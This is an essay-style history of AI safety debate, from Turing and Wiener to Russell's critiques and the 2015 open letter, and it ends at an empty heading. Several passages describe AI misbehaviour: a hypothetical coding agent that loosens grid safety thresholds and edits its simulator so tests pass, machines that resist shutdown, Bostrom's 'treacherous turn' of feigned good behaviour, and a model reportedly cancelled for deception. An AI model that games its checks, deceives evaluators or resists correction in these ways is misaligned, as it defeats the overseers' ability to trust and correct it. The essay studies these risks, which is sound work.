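# The gap between research on AI capabilities and public debate about the consequences of advanced AI

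## What Russell claims, and what would count as evidence

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have aimed to build machines that can do the intellectual work people do. Most AI research is capabilities research, which mainly aims to make AI systems able to do more. AI safety research, which mainly aims to reduce the risks of AI systems, is a much smaller field. Scientists, companies and governments disagree about whether that imbalance is dangerous, and about whether public debate on advanced AI (systems that match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks) does anything to make up for it.

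Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has complained about the imbalance for more than a decade. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, which more than 1,500 universities use. In a 2023 TIME profile, Henshall writes that Russell spent the first half of his career helping to speed up AI, then became preoccupied around 2013 with what would happen if the work succeeded. In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a Berkeley research centre on AI safety.

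Russell made his complaint most plainly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an October 2019 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He wrote that huge scientific and technical resources were going into ever more capable AI, "with very little thought devoted to what happens if we succeed". He compared this to a plan for moving the human race to Mars that ignored what anyone would breathe, drink or eat on arrival. He had hoped to find serious debate, with people weighing risks against benefits, proposing solutions and looking for flaws in them, but as far as he knew, that was not yet happening.

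He has repeated the complaint since, though not always about the same people. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, wrote that the AI literature seldom considers the question "What if we succeed?" In February 2026 Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reported Russell's warning that the race between companies could risk human extinction. In November Russell told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that AI developers had long paid too little attention to ethical questions and had concentrated on making useful programs, according to Daily Baltic's English summary, *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). He said this had to change now that algorithms were taking on work in justice systems and critical infrastructure. Evidence that refutes one version of the complaint may not refute the others, because they differ in scope.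 The "we" of 2019 is more or less everybody, the 2022 version concerns a body of academic writing, and the 2026 version concerns developers and a range of ethical questions much wider than machines that outthink people.

### Why the consequences would need thought in advance

Russell gives a technical reason to worry about AI, even though engineers make many technologies safe as they develop them. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people supply a fixed objective and the machine works out which actions best achieve it. A route-finding program is given a destination and a quantity to minimize, such as travel time. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. This approach works well in chess, where the rules define winning completely. Russell argues that outside such settings people are very unlikely to write down everything they care about,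 and nothing in the machine's objective protects what they leave out.

The omission matters little when a machine is weak. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of an interview from that autumn, Russell gave the example of a robot that can only roll around a laboratory. It can safely obey "go to the lift", because people can foresee nearly everything it might do. When a system has many more options in the open world, people face the problem of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food. A capable machine also has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it cannot reach its objective when it is off, and neither problem requires the machine to be malicious or conscious.

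Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, both then at Russell's centre, illustrate the mechanism in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) with a hypothetical website that recommends content. Its designers care about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value to people is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

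The paper plots the result as a curve. The figures below use its formulas with an illustrative starting point, for a system that is assumed to move resources evenly from the two omitted things to the two measured ones. None of the four can fall below zero.

| Stage of optimisation | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score on the incomplete objective | Total value to people |
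|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Limit | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the first half of the process, pursuing the incomplete objective makes everyone better off. After that, the score keeps rising while the total falls, eventually to below its starting level. Designers who watch only the score do not see this decline. This part of the argument is the most relevant to thinking ahead, because good early results are what one would expect to see before the harm.

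The loss in the table is modest because the omitted quantities stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a worse general result. Suppose that no single attribute can grow or shrink without limit while the total stays above a given level, and that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Then pushing any fixed, incomplete objective to its limit eventually takes the total below any chosen level. They also prove that people can end up better off if they revise the objective at regular intervals as the world changes. In the table, that means someone checks at the second row and can still change the objective.

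*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) moves the argument closer to present systems by describing a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The number of outages drops, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The harm depends on the agent's competence, because a clumsy agent would struggle to get a single change accepted.

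Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, an objective safe enough for a very capable agent would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Their basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome provides no information about the value of any other, which is surely too pessimistic, and they relax this assumption only in part. They acknowledge that most known cases of "reward hacking", where a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign, and that researchers disagree considerably about how likely a catastrophe is. They also prove that limiting an agent's capability to the right degree can avoid catastrophe and still produce useful results. These proofs show that Russell's worry is coherent and what it depends on, but they cannot show how often real systems meet the conditions.

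Russell proposes dropping the fixed objective. *If We Succeed* describes a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do and say. Under certain assumptions, such a machine has no incentive to resist being switched off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it has misjudged what that person wants. In the November 2026 interview, Russell was still proposing machines that stay uncertain about their goals. According to InternetUA, he had said a month earlier that perfect alignment between machines and people was unattainable, and had called for mandatory state certification of AI models before release, similar to that for passenger aircraft.

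### Four kinds of "thought"

"Very little thought" could mean several things, four of which matter here: little research on risks, little media attention, little public concern, or little deliberation. Deliberation here means that people who disagree exchange reasons and evidence in order to reach a decision. The four require different evidence and have not changed at the same rate.

Research effort is the only one of the four that can be measured in the same units as capabilities research. An analyst can count papers, money or people on both sides and calculate a ratio. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), whose 25 authors include Russell, estimates that 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. Any such figure depends on how the analyst defines "safety". Russell defines it narrowly. In 2022 he said other writers had covered bias, surveillance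 and disinformation admirably, and he limited his own discussion to the consequences of general-purpose AI. An analyst who also counts AI ethics research, which covers fairness, privacy and accountability in systems already in use, will get a larger share from the same papers.

Counts of papers also miss what companies do internally. In autumn 2026 The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported that OpenAI had scrapped a model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said. Running tests that can stop a release certainly counts as thinking about consequences. But one cancelled model doesn't show how much of this thinking companies do, and Russell's remark suggests he found it overdue.

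Evidence of media attention, such as articles, airtime, searches and posts, is easy to gather, and there was plenty of it in September 2026. PBS News' *AI researcher warns companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) described concerns that had "erupted across the tech world". It also discussed a charge by Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI, that the industry understands the potential risks and is moving ahead anyway. Later that month, in CBS News' *AI risks*, a correspondent interviewed Geoffrey Hinton and others about the dangers and asked Andrew Ng, a prominent sceptic, whether to take those dangers seriously.

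UW News' *Q&A* (2026), from the University of Washington, linked that month's news to "a new wave of political and societal fear", which may well be right but is an impression. Evidence about public concern comes from surveys rather than headlines, preferably surveys in which comparable samples answer the same question over several years, because changing a question's wording or form can by itself change the answers (a framing effect). Such surveys measure how worried people say they are, but people may be very worried and still have heard few of the arguments.

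Deliberation is the hardest of the four to measure, and it is the one Russell's 2019 article describes most fully. Someone has to read the record of a hearing, debate or citizens' panel and judge whether participants answered the other side's actual argument, whether anyone offered evidence that could have changed a mind, and whether any proposal changed in response to an objection. Two careful readers might score the same transcript differently, which weakens the measure but doesn't make it useless.

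Attention can rise a long way without any change in deliberation. In what Russell calls a "media-fueled exchange" with Elon Musk, the Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. If ten news outlets carry the remark on Monday and a hundred carry it by Friday, attention has grown tenfold, but readers still have no estimate of how likely a loss of control is and no account of how a machine with an incomplete objective would stay in check. The remark does raise a real consideration, since delay could lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Deliberation would have begun if someone had asked how many lives were at stake and how that compared with the risk, and the other side had replied.

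In Russell's own view, two of these quantities diverged in 2023. He was pessimistic about research, telling Henshall that general-purpose AI now seemed much more likely to arrive before anyone worked out how to make it safe. Yet on balance he felt more hopeful than a decade earlier, because an open letter that he and more than 30,000 others had signed that March, together with recent advances in AI, had made governments receptive to the message about safety. He said that after the letter "humanity returned to the office", a reference to his book, where he had compared humanity to someone who answers a warning of approaching aliens with an out-of-office email.

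### How much is given, and how much is enough

Russell's sentence combines a factual claim about how much thought people give to the consequences of advanced AI with a value judgement that it is too little. The amount is a matter of fact, even where it is hard to measure. Judging it too small requires a standard for what would be enough, which measurement cannot provide.

Bengio and colleagues make both a factual claim and a judgement. They estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are on safety, and they argue that large technology companies and public funders should spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give a meaningful result, because the first is a share of publications and the second is a share of spending that also covers ethical use.

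The argument for raising the low share to the high one needs further premises, and the paper states several. Its authors hold that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. They think that the technical problems are unlikely to solve themselves as systems improve, and that more work could make progress because there has been comparatively little so far. They admit that they do not know whether technical work can solve the problems in time. A reader who accepts all these premises has good reason to want much more than 3%, but the paper contains no calculation that leads to a third rather than a tenth or a half.

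Critics disagree with Russell about different things. Ng, who likened the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars, can accept that few people work on the problem and still think few is the right number for now. The psychologist Steven Pinker comes closer to disputing that few people work on it. He argued that the safety culture of advanced societies will take care of serious risks, which would mean that much of the necessary thinking already happens in ordinary engineering, where nobody calls it AI safety. Russell answered both men in the 2019 article.

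Other critics disagree about which consequences deserve attention. ERR's *Dan Bogdanov* (2026) appeared about six weeks before ERR's interview with Russell. Bogdanov, a security researcher who directs an institute at the Estonian company Cybernetica, calls talk of AI that breaks into computer systems on its own a smokescreen, behind which more mundane cyber and economic risks are creeping up. He also says that such talk serves stock-market interests. He and Russell could agree on every count of papers and news stories and still disagree about whether more work on loss of control would be an improvement.

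## Early warnings and the field's slow response, 1951 to 2013

People were asking what success in AI would lead to before AI was an organised field. The British mathematician Alan Turing took up the question in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), five years before the summer programme at Dartmouth College that officially began the field. It was a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme in which a guest gave a presentation each week and a panel discussed it. The panel's regulars included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, so Turing was speaking to both the general public and some well-qualified critics.

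Turing described how machines might learn and improve. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes both remarks. Turing offered no safeguard. He expected intellectuals to oppose such machines for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

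### Wiener and Good

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2017) quotes him on his decision to move from "the greatest secrecy to a position of the greatest publicity" about the dangers of new technology. In December 1959 he lectured to a committee on science and human welfare at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The journal *Science* printed a version of the lecture the following May.

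In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener disputed the common assumption that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and that people can therefore always correct it. His counterexample was a checkers program that reviewed the record of past games and adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

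Wiener's main argument assumes only that a machine is faster than people, not that it is smarter. To correct a machine, an operator needs both an off switch and information that arrives in time to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can't sense where his limbs are. An operator with a working off switch may likewise not know until too late that he needs to use it. People who can't intervene in time, Wiener wrote, had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

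He gave two examples. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may make so many unsalable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight a nuclear war has to train on a war game because it can't train on real wars. If the game's scoring rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country doesn't survive. Like the recommendation website that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described in 2021, both machines pursue a goal that differs from what people want.

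Wiener proposed that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance. He called it naive to assume that the faster we rush to use new powers, the better. This is the closest precursor to Russell's complaint, since both concern the relation between two rates of progress. Wiener offered little of a plan, asking scientists to imagine where their work might lead while conceding that science develops over so long a period that any one of them sees only a small part of it.

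I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, agreed that the stakes were enormous but reached nearly the opposite conclusion about how quickly to proceed. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The paper grew out of talks to a conference at a neuropsychiatric institute and to a meeting of engineers, and its abstract is mostly about how a theory of the brain might help someone build such a machine.

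Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. A few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had described how such a machine might be built. He thought the hard part would be making a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, but for a little extra money it could have the baby Newton's. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He thought that sooner or later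 there should be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

The 1965 paper is famous for the claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, but Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* cuts the sentence off before this condition, which makes the claim read as pure promise. The condition also assumes a lot, because a machine that willingly explains how to control it is already largely under control.

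In 1959 Good wrote that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970, as lukeprog quotes him, he was arguing that switching off the power would not be a simple solution, because a machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid and later replace them with robots. He wanted someone to start an association to consider the matter, and hoped people would discuss the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

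Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had a different worry. He had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions. It disturbed him that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers certain jobs, such as therapist or judge, even if computers can do them, because those jobs call for human understanding and respect. Solving Wiener's problem would not answer this objection, which applies even to a machine that does exactly what its owners want.

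### A question at the end of the textbook

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell traces his own interest to a scene in David Lodge's novel *Small World*. A young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent ones what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and the question causes consternation. Russell thought one could ask the leading figures in AI a similar question, since in his view they had hardly considered what would happen if they succeeded.

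Russell and Norvig called the final section of the first edition of their textbook, published in 1995, "What If We Do Succeed?" By Russell's account, they pointed to possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion.

The third edition, published in 2010, was much more specific. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), its section on the ethics and risks of AI gives one or two paragraphs to each of five risks, including lost jobs, lost accountability and undesirable uses, and three and a half pages to a sixth, that success might mean the end of the human race. Russell and Norvig identify three sources of danger. A system may misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening. Its designers may give it the wrong objective. For example, a machine told to minimise human suffering might conclude that it should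 end the human race as soon as possible, because people will always find a way to suffer. Finally, a system that learns may develop behaviour that nobody intended. They consider this last danger unique to AI and the most serious of the three.

Russell and Norvig also explained why even a carefully chosen fixed objective would be a mistake. If someone in 1800 had built a very powerful machine and given it the prevailing morals of the time, it would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But a machine that revises its own values might reason that people kill insects for having primitive brains, and that human brains are primitive compared with its own. Russell and Norvig took much of this from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the 2013 post. MIRI was openly pleased by the "mainstream academic exposure". According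 to *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a passage before the book's final chapters also raises the problem of making sure that what people create is really friendly.

By 2010 the standard textbook presented students with a serious version of the argument, but this did not make it a research topic. Russell recalls that most of the people who had begun to worry about superhuman AI by then were outside mainstream AI research. The fourth edition (2020) added pages on risk and also dropped the standard model as the book's starting assumption.

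### The panel of 2008–09

The closest thing to the association Good had wanted was a temporary panel on long-term AI futures, set up 38 years after his request. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned it as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional association, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its task was to review and respond to concerns about the loss of human control, and its terms of reference mentioned Good's intelligence explosion by name. AAAI's page on the panel lists 25 members including the chairs, among them Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun and Andrew Ng, who later compared such concerns to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky was a member.

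After several months of email and telephone calls, 19 people met for two days in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In July, six panellists presented highlights in a one-hour session at IJCAI (2009), a large AI conference. Horvitz and Selman's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), came out in August.

The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on those questions suggested that researchers tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, share the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort", and refocus on shorter-term challenges. Other parts of the report have aged better. The panellists wanted work on privacy and on systems that can explain their reasoning, and urged research on malicious uses of AI, such as malware that learns about its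 victims, before any criminal had tried them. They also discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system does costly and unforeseen things, and what it would mean for machines to act as if they cared about people.

On loss of control, some panellists recommended work to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds. Horvitz and Selman expected this work to improve understanding of how likely one was. Yet before anyone had done it, the subgroup proposed to tell the public that the probability was low. The interim report doesn't set out the reasons for comfort that scientists were meant to share. The panel did support research into verifying how complex systems behave, which Wiener would have recognised as part of his remedy.

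The chairs chose Asilomar partly for its symbolism. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. The year before, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg had asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. The meeting largely replaced that pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. Horvitz and Selman hoped for a report as concise and readable as the one from 1975, but wrote that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had faced an urgent problem with a technique that already worked, whereas AI's progress had been "relatively graceful" and had often disappointed its own researchers.

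That is a real difference. Nobody at the 2009 meeting proposed a pause, because there was no particular experiment to stop. The biologists also had to decide whether to resume work and under what rules, which gave their discussion a definite end that the AI panel's lacked. But slow progress is a weak reason to leave the question alone. Wiener's argument implies that a period of slow progress is the best time to start, because people then have a chance to understand the technology as it develops.

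Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the roots of that long-running study to the panel. The study's 2016 report said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. This surprised Russell, who wrote that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly claimed that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible.

### Why the question waited

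The usual explanations for the delay are that advanced AI seemed distant, that the field's funding collapsed twice after inflated promises, and that the subject sounded like science fiction. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

The belief that advanced AI was far off explains the 2009 panel's response well. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled a general feeling on the panel that AI needed careful study but that there was "no high urgency". Five years on, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. If a new technical result moved them where decades-old arguments had not, they had probably seen little urgency because advanced AI seemed distant. This does not explain the early years, when some researchers expected quick success. The Dartmouth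 organisers thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance in a single summer, on problems that included getting machines to use language and improve themselves. In the 1960s Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the century. Researchers with such expectations had the strongest reason to ask what would come after success, but Russell's account suggests that few did.

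The slumps are well attested. Russell describes a first bubble that burst in the late 1960s, when machine translation and early machine learning disappointed, and a 1973 report for the British government that found no part of the field had produced the major impact it had promised. A second boom, in the 1980s, was based on expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to practical problems. When these proved inadequate for many of their tasks, an "AI winter" followed, and Russell's course at Berkeley had 25 students in 1990, against more than 900 when he wrote the book. Russell doesn't say that the slumps made researchers avoid discussing the dangers of highly capable programs, though this is plausible, since they were struggling to show that their programs worked at all. He says they learned to do their homework and make the field more mathematical. The first slump also came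 too late to explain the silence of the decade before it.

The link with science fiction has the best documentary support, some of it from the time. Good complained in 1965 that people seldom made his point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously (flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints the passage). Of the 13 dated entries in lukeprog's timeline up to 1993, four begin with a play or a work of fiction and three more with Good. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman described the panel as sceptical of views "expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". According to Selman's slides, the warnings came from outside AI and the panel found them too alarmist. These sources show that the association existed and that leading researchers mentioned it when they explained their doubts. It is harder to say whether they would have listened to the same argument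 from a colleague, though Wiener and Good were mathematicians rather than novelists.

By 2013 a colleague, Russell, was making this argument. That summer he organised a panel at the conference series where the 2009 group had presented its highlights. In his slides, *The Future of AI* (2013), he gave "the more intelligent, the better" as the field's reason for its work and said that an industrial and military race was under way. Thrun, a member of the 2009 panel, also spoke. In November Russell first presented his ideas to the public, at an art gallery in south London, to an audience of mostly retired people. He told them that the arrival of superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in the future of humanity, bigger than a visit from aliens. The argument reached a much larger audience through Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014 and an open letter in 2015.

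## The question becomes public, 2014 to 2018

In April 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking used the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine, to write an article about AI with Russell and two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek of MIT. *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014) first ran online, and the British newspaper The Independent reprinted it on 1 May as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. The four scientists warned that dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". Good had complained in 1965 that people seldom discussed such machines outside science fiction.

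They argued that no physical law rules out arrangements of particles that compute better than a human brain, and that such a machine could keep improving its own design, as Good had suggested. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can. They complained that people were responding to AI more or less as if an alien civilisation had sent word that it would arrive in a few decades and they had replied "OK, call us when you get here". They said that little serious research was going on outside non-profit institutes, and named four, including MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

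That complaint about research effort holds up. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a 2017 guest post by Seb Farquhar for AI Impacts, reports that those two institutes did almost all the AI safety work of 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them. The article was weaker on the risk itself, listing things a superhuman machine might do, such as outsmart financial markets and manipulate leaders, without explaining why people would have trouble controlling it.

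### Russell's reply to "The Myth of AI"

Russell supplied the explanation that November, in a comment on the website Edge.org. He was replying to *The Myth Of AI* (2014), a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier about the alarm that Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had raised. Lanier objected to the mythology around AI, which he compared to religion, but not to its techniques. He said the mythology led to inflated promises and then to collapses in funding, and that it hid the people whose work made the programs function, such as the translators who are not paid when translation software copies their texts.

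Lanier asked his audience to imagine a cheap 3-D-printed drone that can kill a person. Terrorists, bored teenagers or an algorithm might send out swarms of them. He thought it made no difference who or what sent them, because the harm comes from the drone, or "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world. In his view, talk of autonomous algorithms therefore let people avoid the uncomfortable political problem of controlling such devices.

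Russell called his reply "Of Myths and Moonshine". In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and by the next day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell conceded that this proved nothing about AI, and that many arguments for danger were poor, especially those in which machines spontaneously become conscious and evil. He worried instead about a machine that makes very good decisions in pursuit of an objective that does not match human values. Such a machine would have reason to acquire resources and keep itself running.

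He also described the mismatch mathematically. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, and people may care about some of those variables. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later worked through an example in which a recommendation website has four quantities and its objective includes two of them.

Lanier and Russell disagreed about where to put the safeguard. Lanier's plan to control actuators is a good one if the dangerous ones are few and easy to recognise, as killer drones are. Russell had in mind a system connected through the internet to billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure, and nobody can ban those. Lanier was more convincing when he said that no existing algorithm was good enough to run the drones he described, but Russell had not claimed otherwise.

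Russell thought government regulation of basic research would be infeasible and misdirected. He wanted the field to change its own goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and to treat alignment as part of AI, just as containment is part of nuclear fusion research. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and later surveys of researchers included his summary of the risk in their questions.

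### Bostrom's book and the headlines

Many of the other replies on Edge.org were less careful. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), MIRI complained that some contributors had misunderstood the standard case for the risk and had probably not had time to read *Superintelligence*. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and director of the Future of Humanity Institute, had published the book that summer.

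Wiener had warned that a machine might act too fast for people to correct it. Bostrom added a reason why they might not notice that it needed correcting. If a machine's goals differ from its makers' and it misbehaves while it is still weak, they will change it or switch it off, so its best strategy is to behave well until it is strong enough to resist. Bostrom called the moment when it stops behaving well the "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about the goals of a machine that understands its situation.

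Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so people cannot count on a very intelligent machine to work out what is right. He examined safeguards at length, separating those that limit what a machine can do, such as confining it, from those that shape its goals. These arguments do not depend on when such machines arrive, but the book also reported surveys in which researchers guessed at dates, and its critics later concentrated on those guesses.

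*Superintelligence* became a bestseller, with endorsements from Musk and Bill Gates. It also had lines that suited headlines, such as Bostrom's comparison of humanity to "small children playing with a bomb", which the bioethics news site BioEdge quoted.

Journalists often led with the famous people who were worried. In December 2014 Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". About a week later, The Independent ran *Stephen Hawking right about dangers of AI... but for the wrong reasons*, with a picture of Hawking beside the machines from the film *I, Robot*. The article reported the view of computing professor Mark Bishop that computers fundamentally lack understanding and consciousness. Russell had explained the month before that his concern did not depend on consciousness. Neither the article's headline nor its opening mentioned badly specified objectives,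 and a reader would have come away thinking of robots and consciousness instead.

Scientific American wrote that it was one thing for "an easily spooked public" to mistrust AI, "But Gates, Hawking and Musk?" It traced the three men's warnings to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded in 2014. MIRI thought Bostrom's book had heavily informed what Musk and Hawking said. The book can't be the whole explanation, because Hawking's first article came out before the book.

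### The open letter of January 2015

Tegmark's institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the first weekend of 2015 and circulated a letter there. Slashdot's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* credits Russell with drafting the letter and signing it first. Tegmark sought common ground between people who saw an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future) and people who felt that one-sided coverage maligned their field.

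The Future of Life Institute's open letter (2015) recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial. Its signatories observed that AI research had so far focused largely on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose", a milder version of Russell's complaint. They did not ask for a pause or new laws, and the letter does not mention extinction or superintelligence.

More than 70 people had signed the letter by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Nearly 7,000 had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed it, and the total later passed 11,000. The signatories included Hawking, Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three researchers best known for deep learning, also signed. Deep learning is the method behind much of the field's recent progress. Other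 signatories included Horvitz and Selman, whose 2009 panel had found the radical outcomes unlikely, and Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the fears overblown. Because the letter was so mild, signing it strongly suggested support for safety research but was poor evidence that the person expected a catastrophe.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out the attached research agenda. Much of it concerns ordinary problems, such as lost jobs, privacy and autonomous weapons. Legal liability is another example: if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 yearly road deaths in the United States, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits despite the lives saved.

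The technical part distinguishes verification (whether engineers built the system right) from validity (whether they built the right system). A proof about a system typically has the form "if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements". Even if the proof is flawless, the system can be harmful because the assumptions are false in the real world or the requirements were wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner that must pick up as much dirt as possible will empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt again. No proof can rule out wrong requirements, since nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check them against. Two further headings cover control, meaning whether people can still fix a system that they built wrong, and security against attack.

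The problems get harder for more advanced AI. Engineers would like to verify a system that repeatedly rewrites itself, but a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel means that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot be used in the obvious way to confirm that a similar one is reliable. Russell and colleagues justified starting early by comparing the work to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. They wrote that the probability of success in AI need only be non-negligible to justify a modest investment.

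The comparison with home insurance supports modest spending, but a homeowner knows that the policy will pay out, whereas nobody knew whether the research would work. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, helped to pay for the first projects, it said the main risk of its grant was that the research might not contribute usefully to AI safety.

Most of the money came from Musk, who pledged $10 million within days of the letter's release. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). The institute planned to award about $6 million of it in a first round, and Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million to cover all the proposals the reviewers had judged strongest. Of nearly 300 applicants, 37 teams won grants. Three projects were on machines that learn what people want by watching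 them, an approach close to the one Russell favours. Others were on the economic effects of AI and on systems that can explain their decisions. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists $1.5 million for a research centre at Oxford and Cambridge and $136,000 for a study of human control over weapons.

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the outcome but acknowledged flaws. The institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and Open Philanthropy thought the small budgets might be one reason deep learning was under-represented among the winners. If so, the first programme to fund mainstream academics for this work had partly missed the method driving the field. "So far all the investments have been about making the systems more intelligent," Tegmark told Malay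 Mail (2015) when the institute announced the grants.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* shows how much a headline could differ from a research agenda about verification and liability.

### Were the experts worried?

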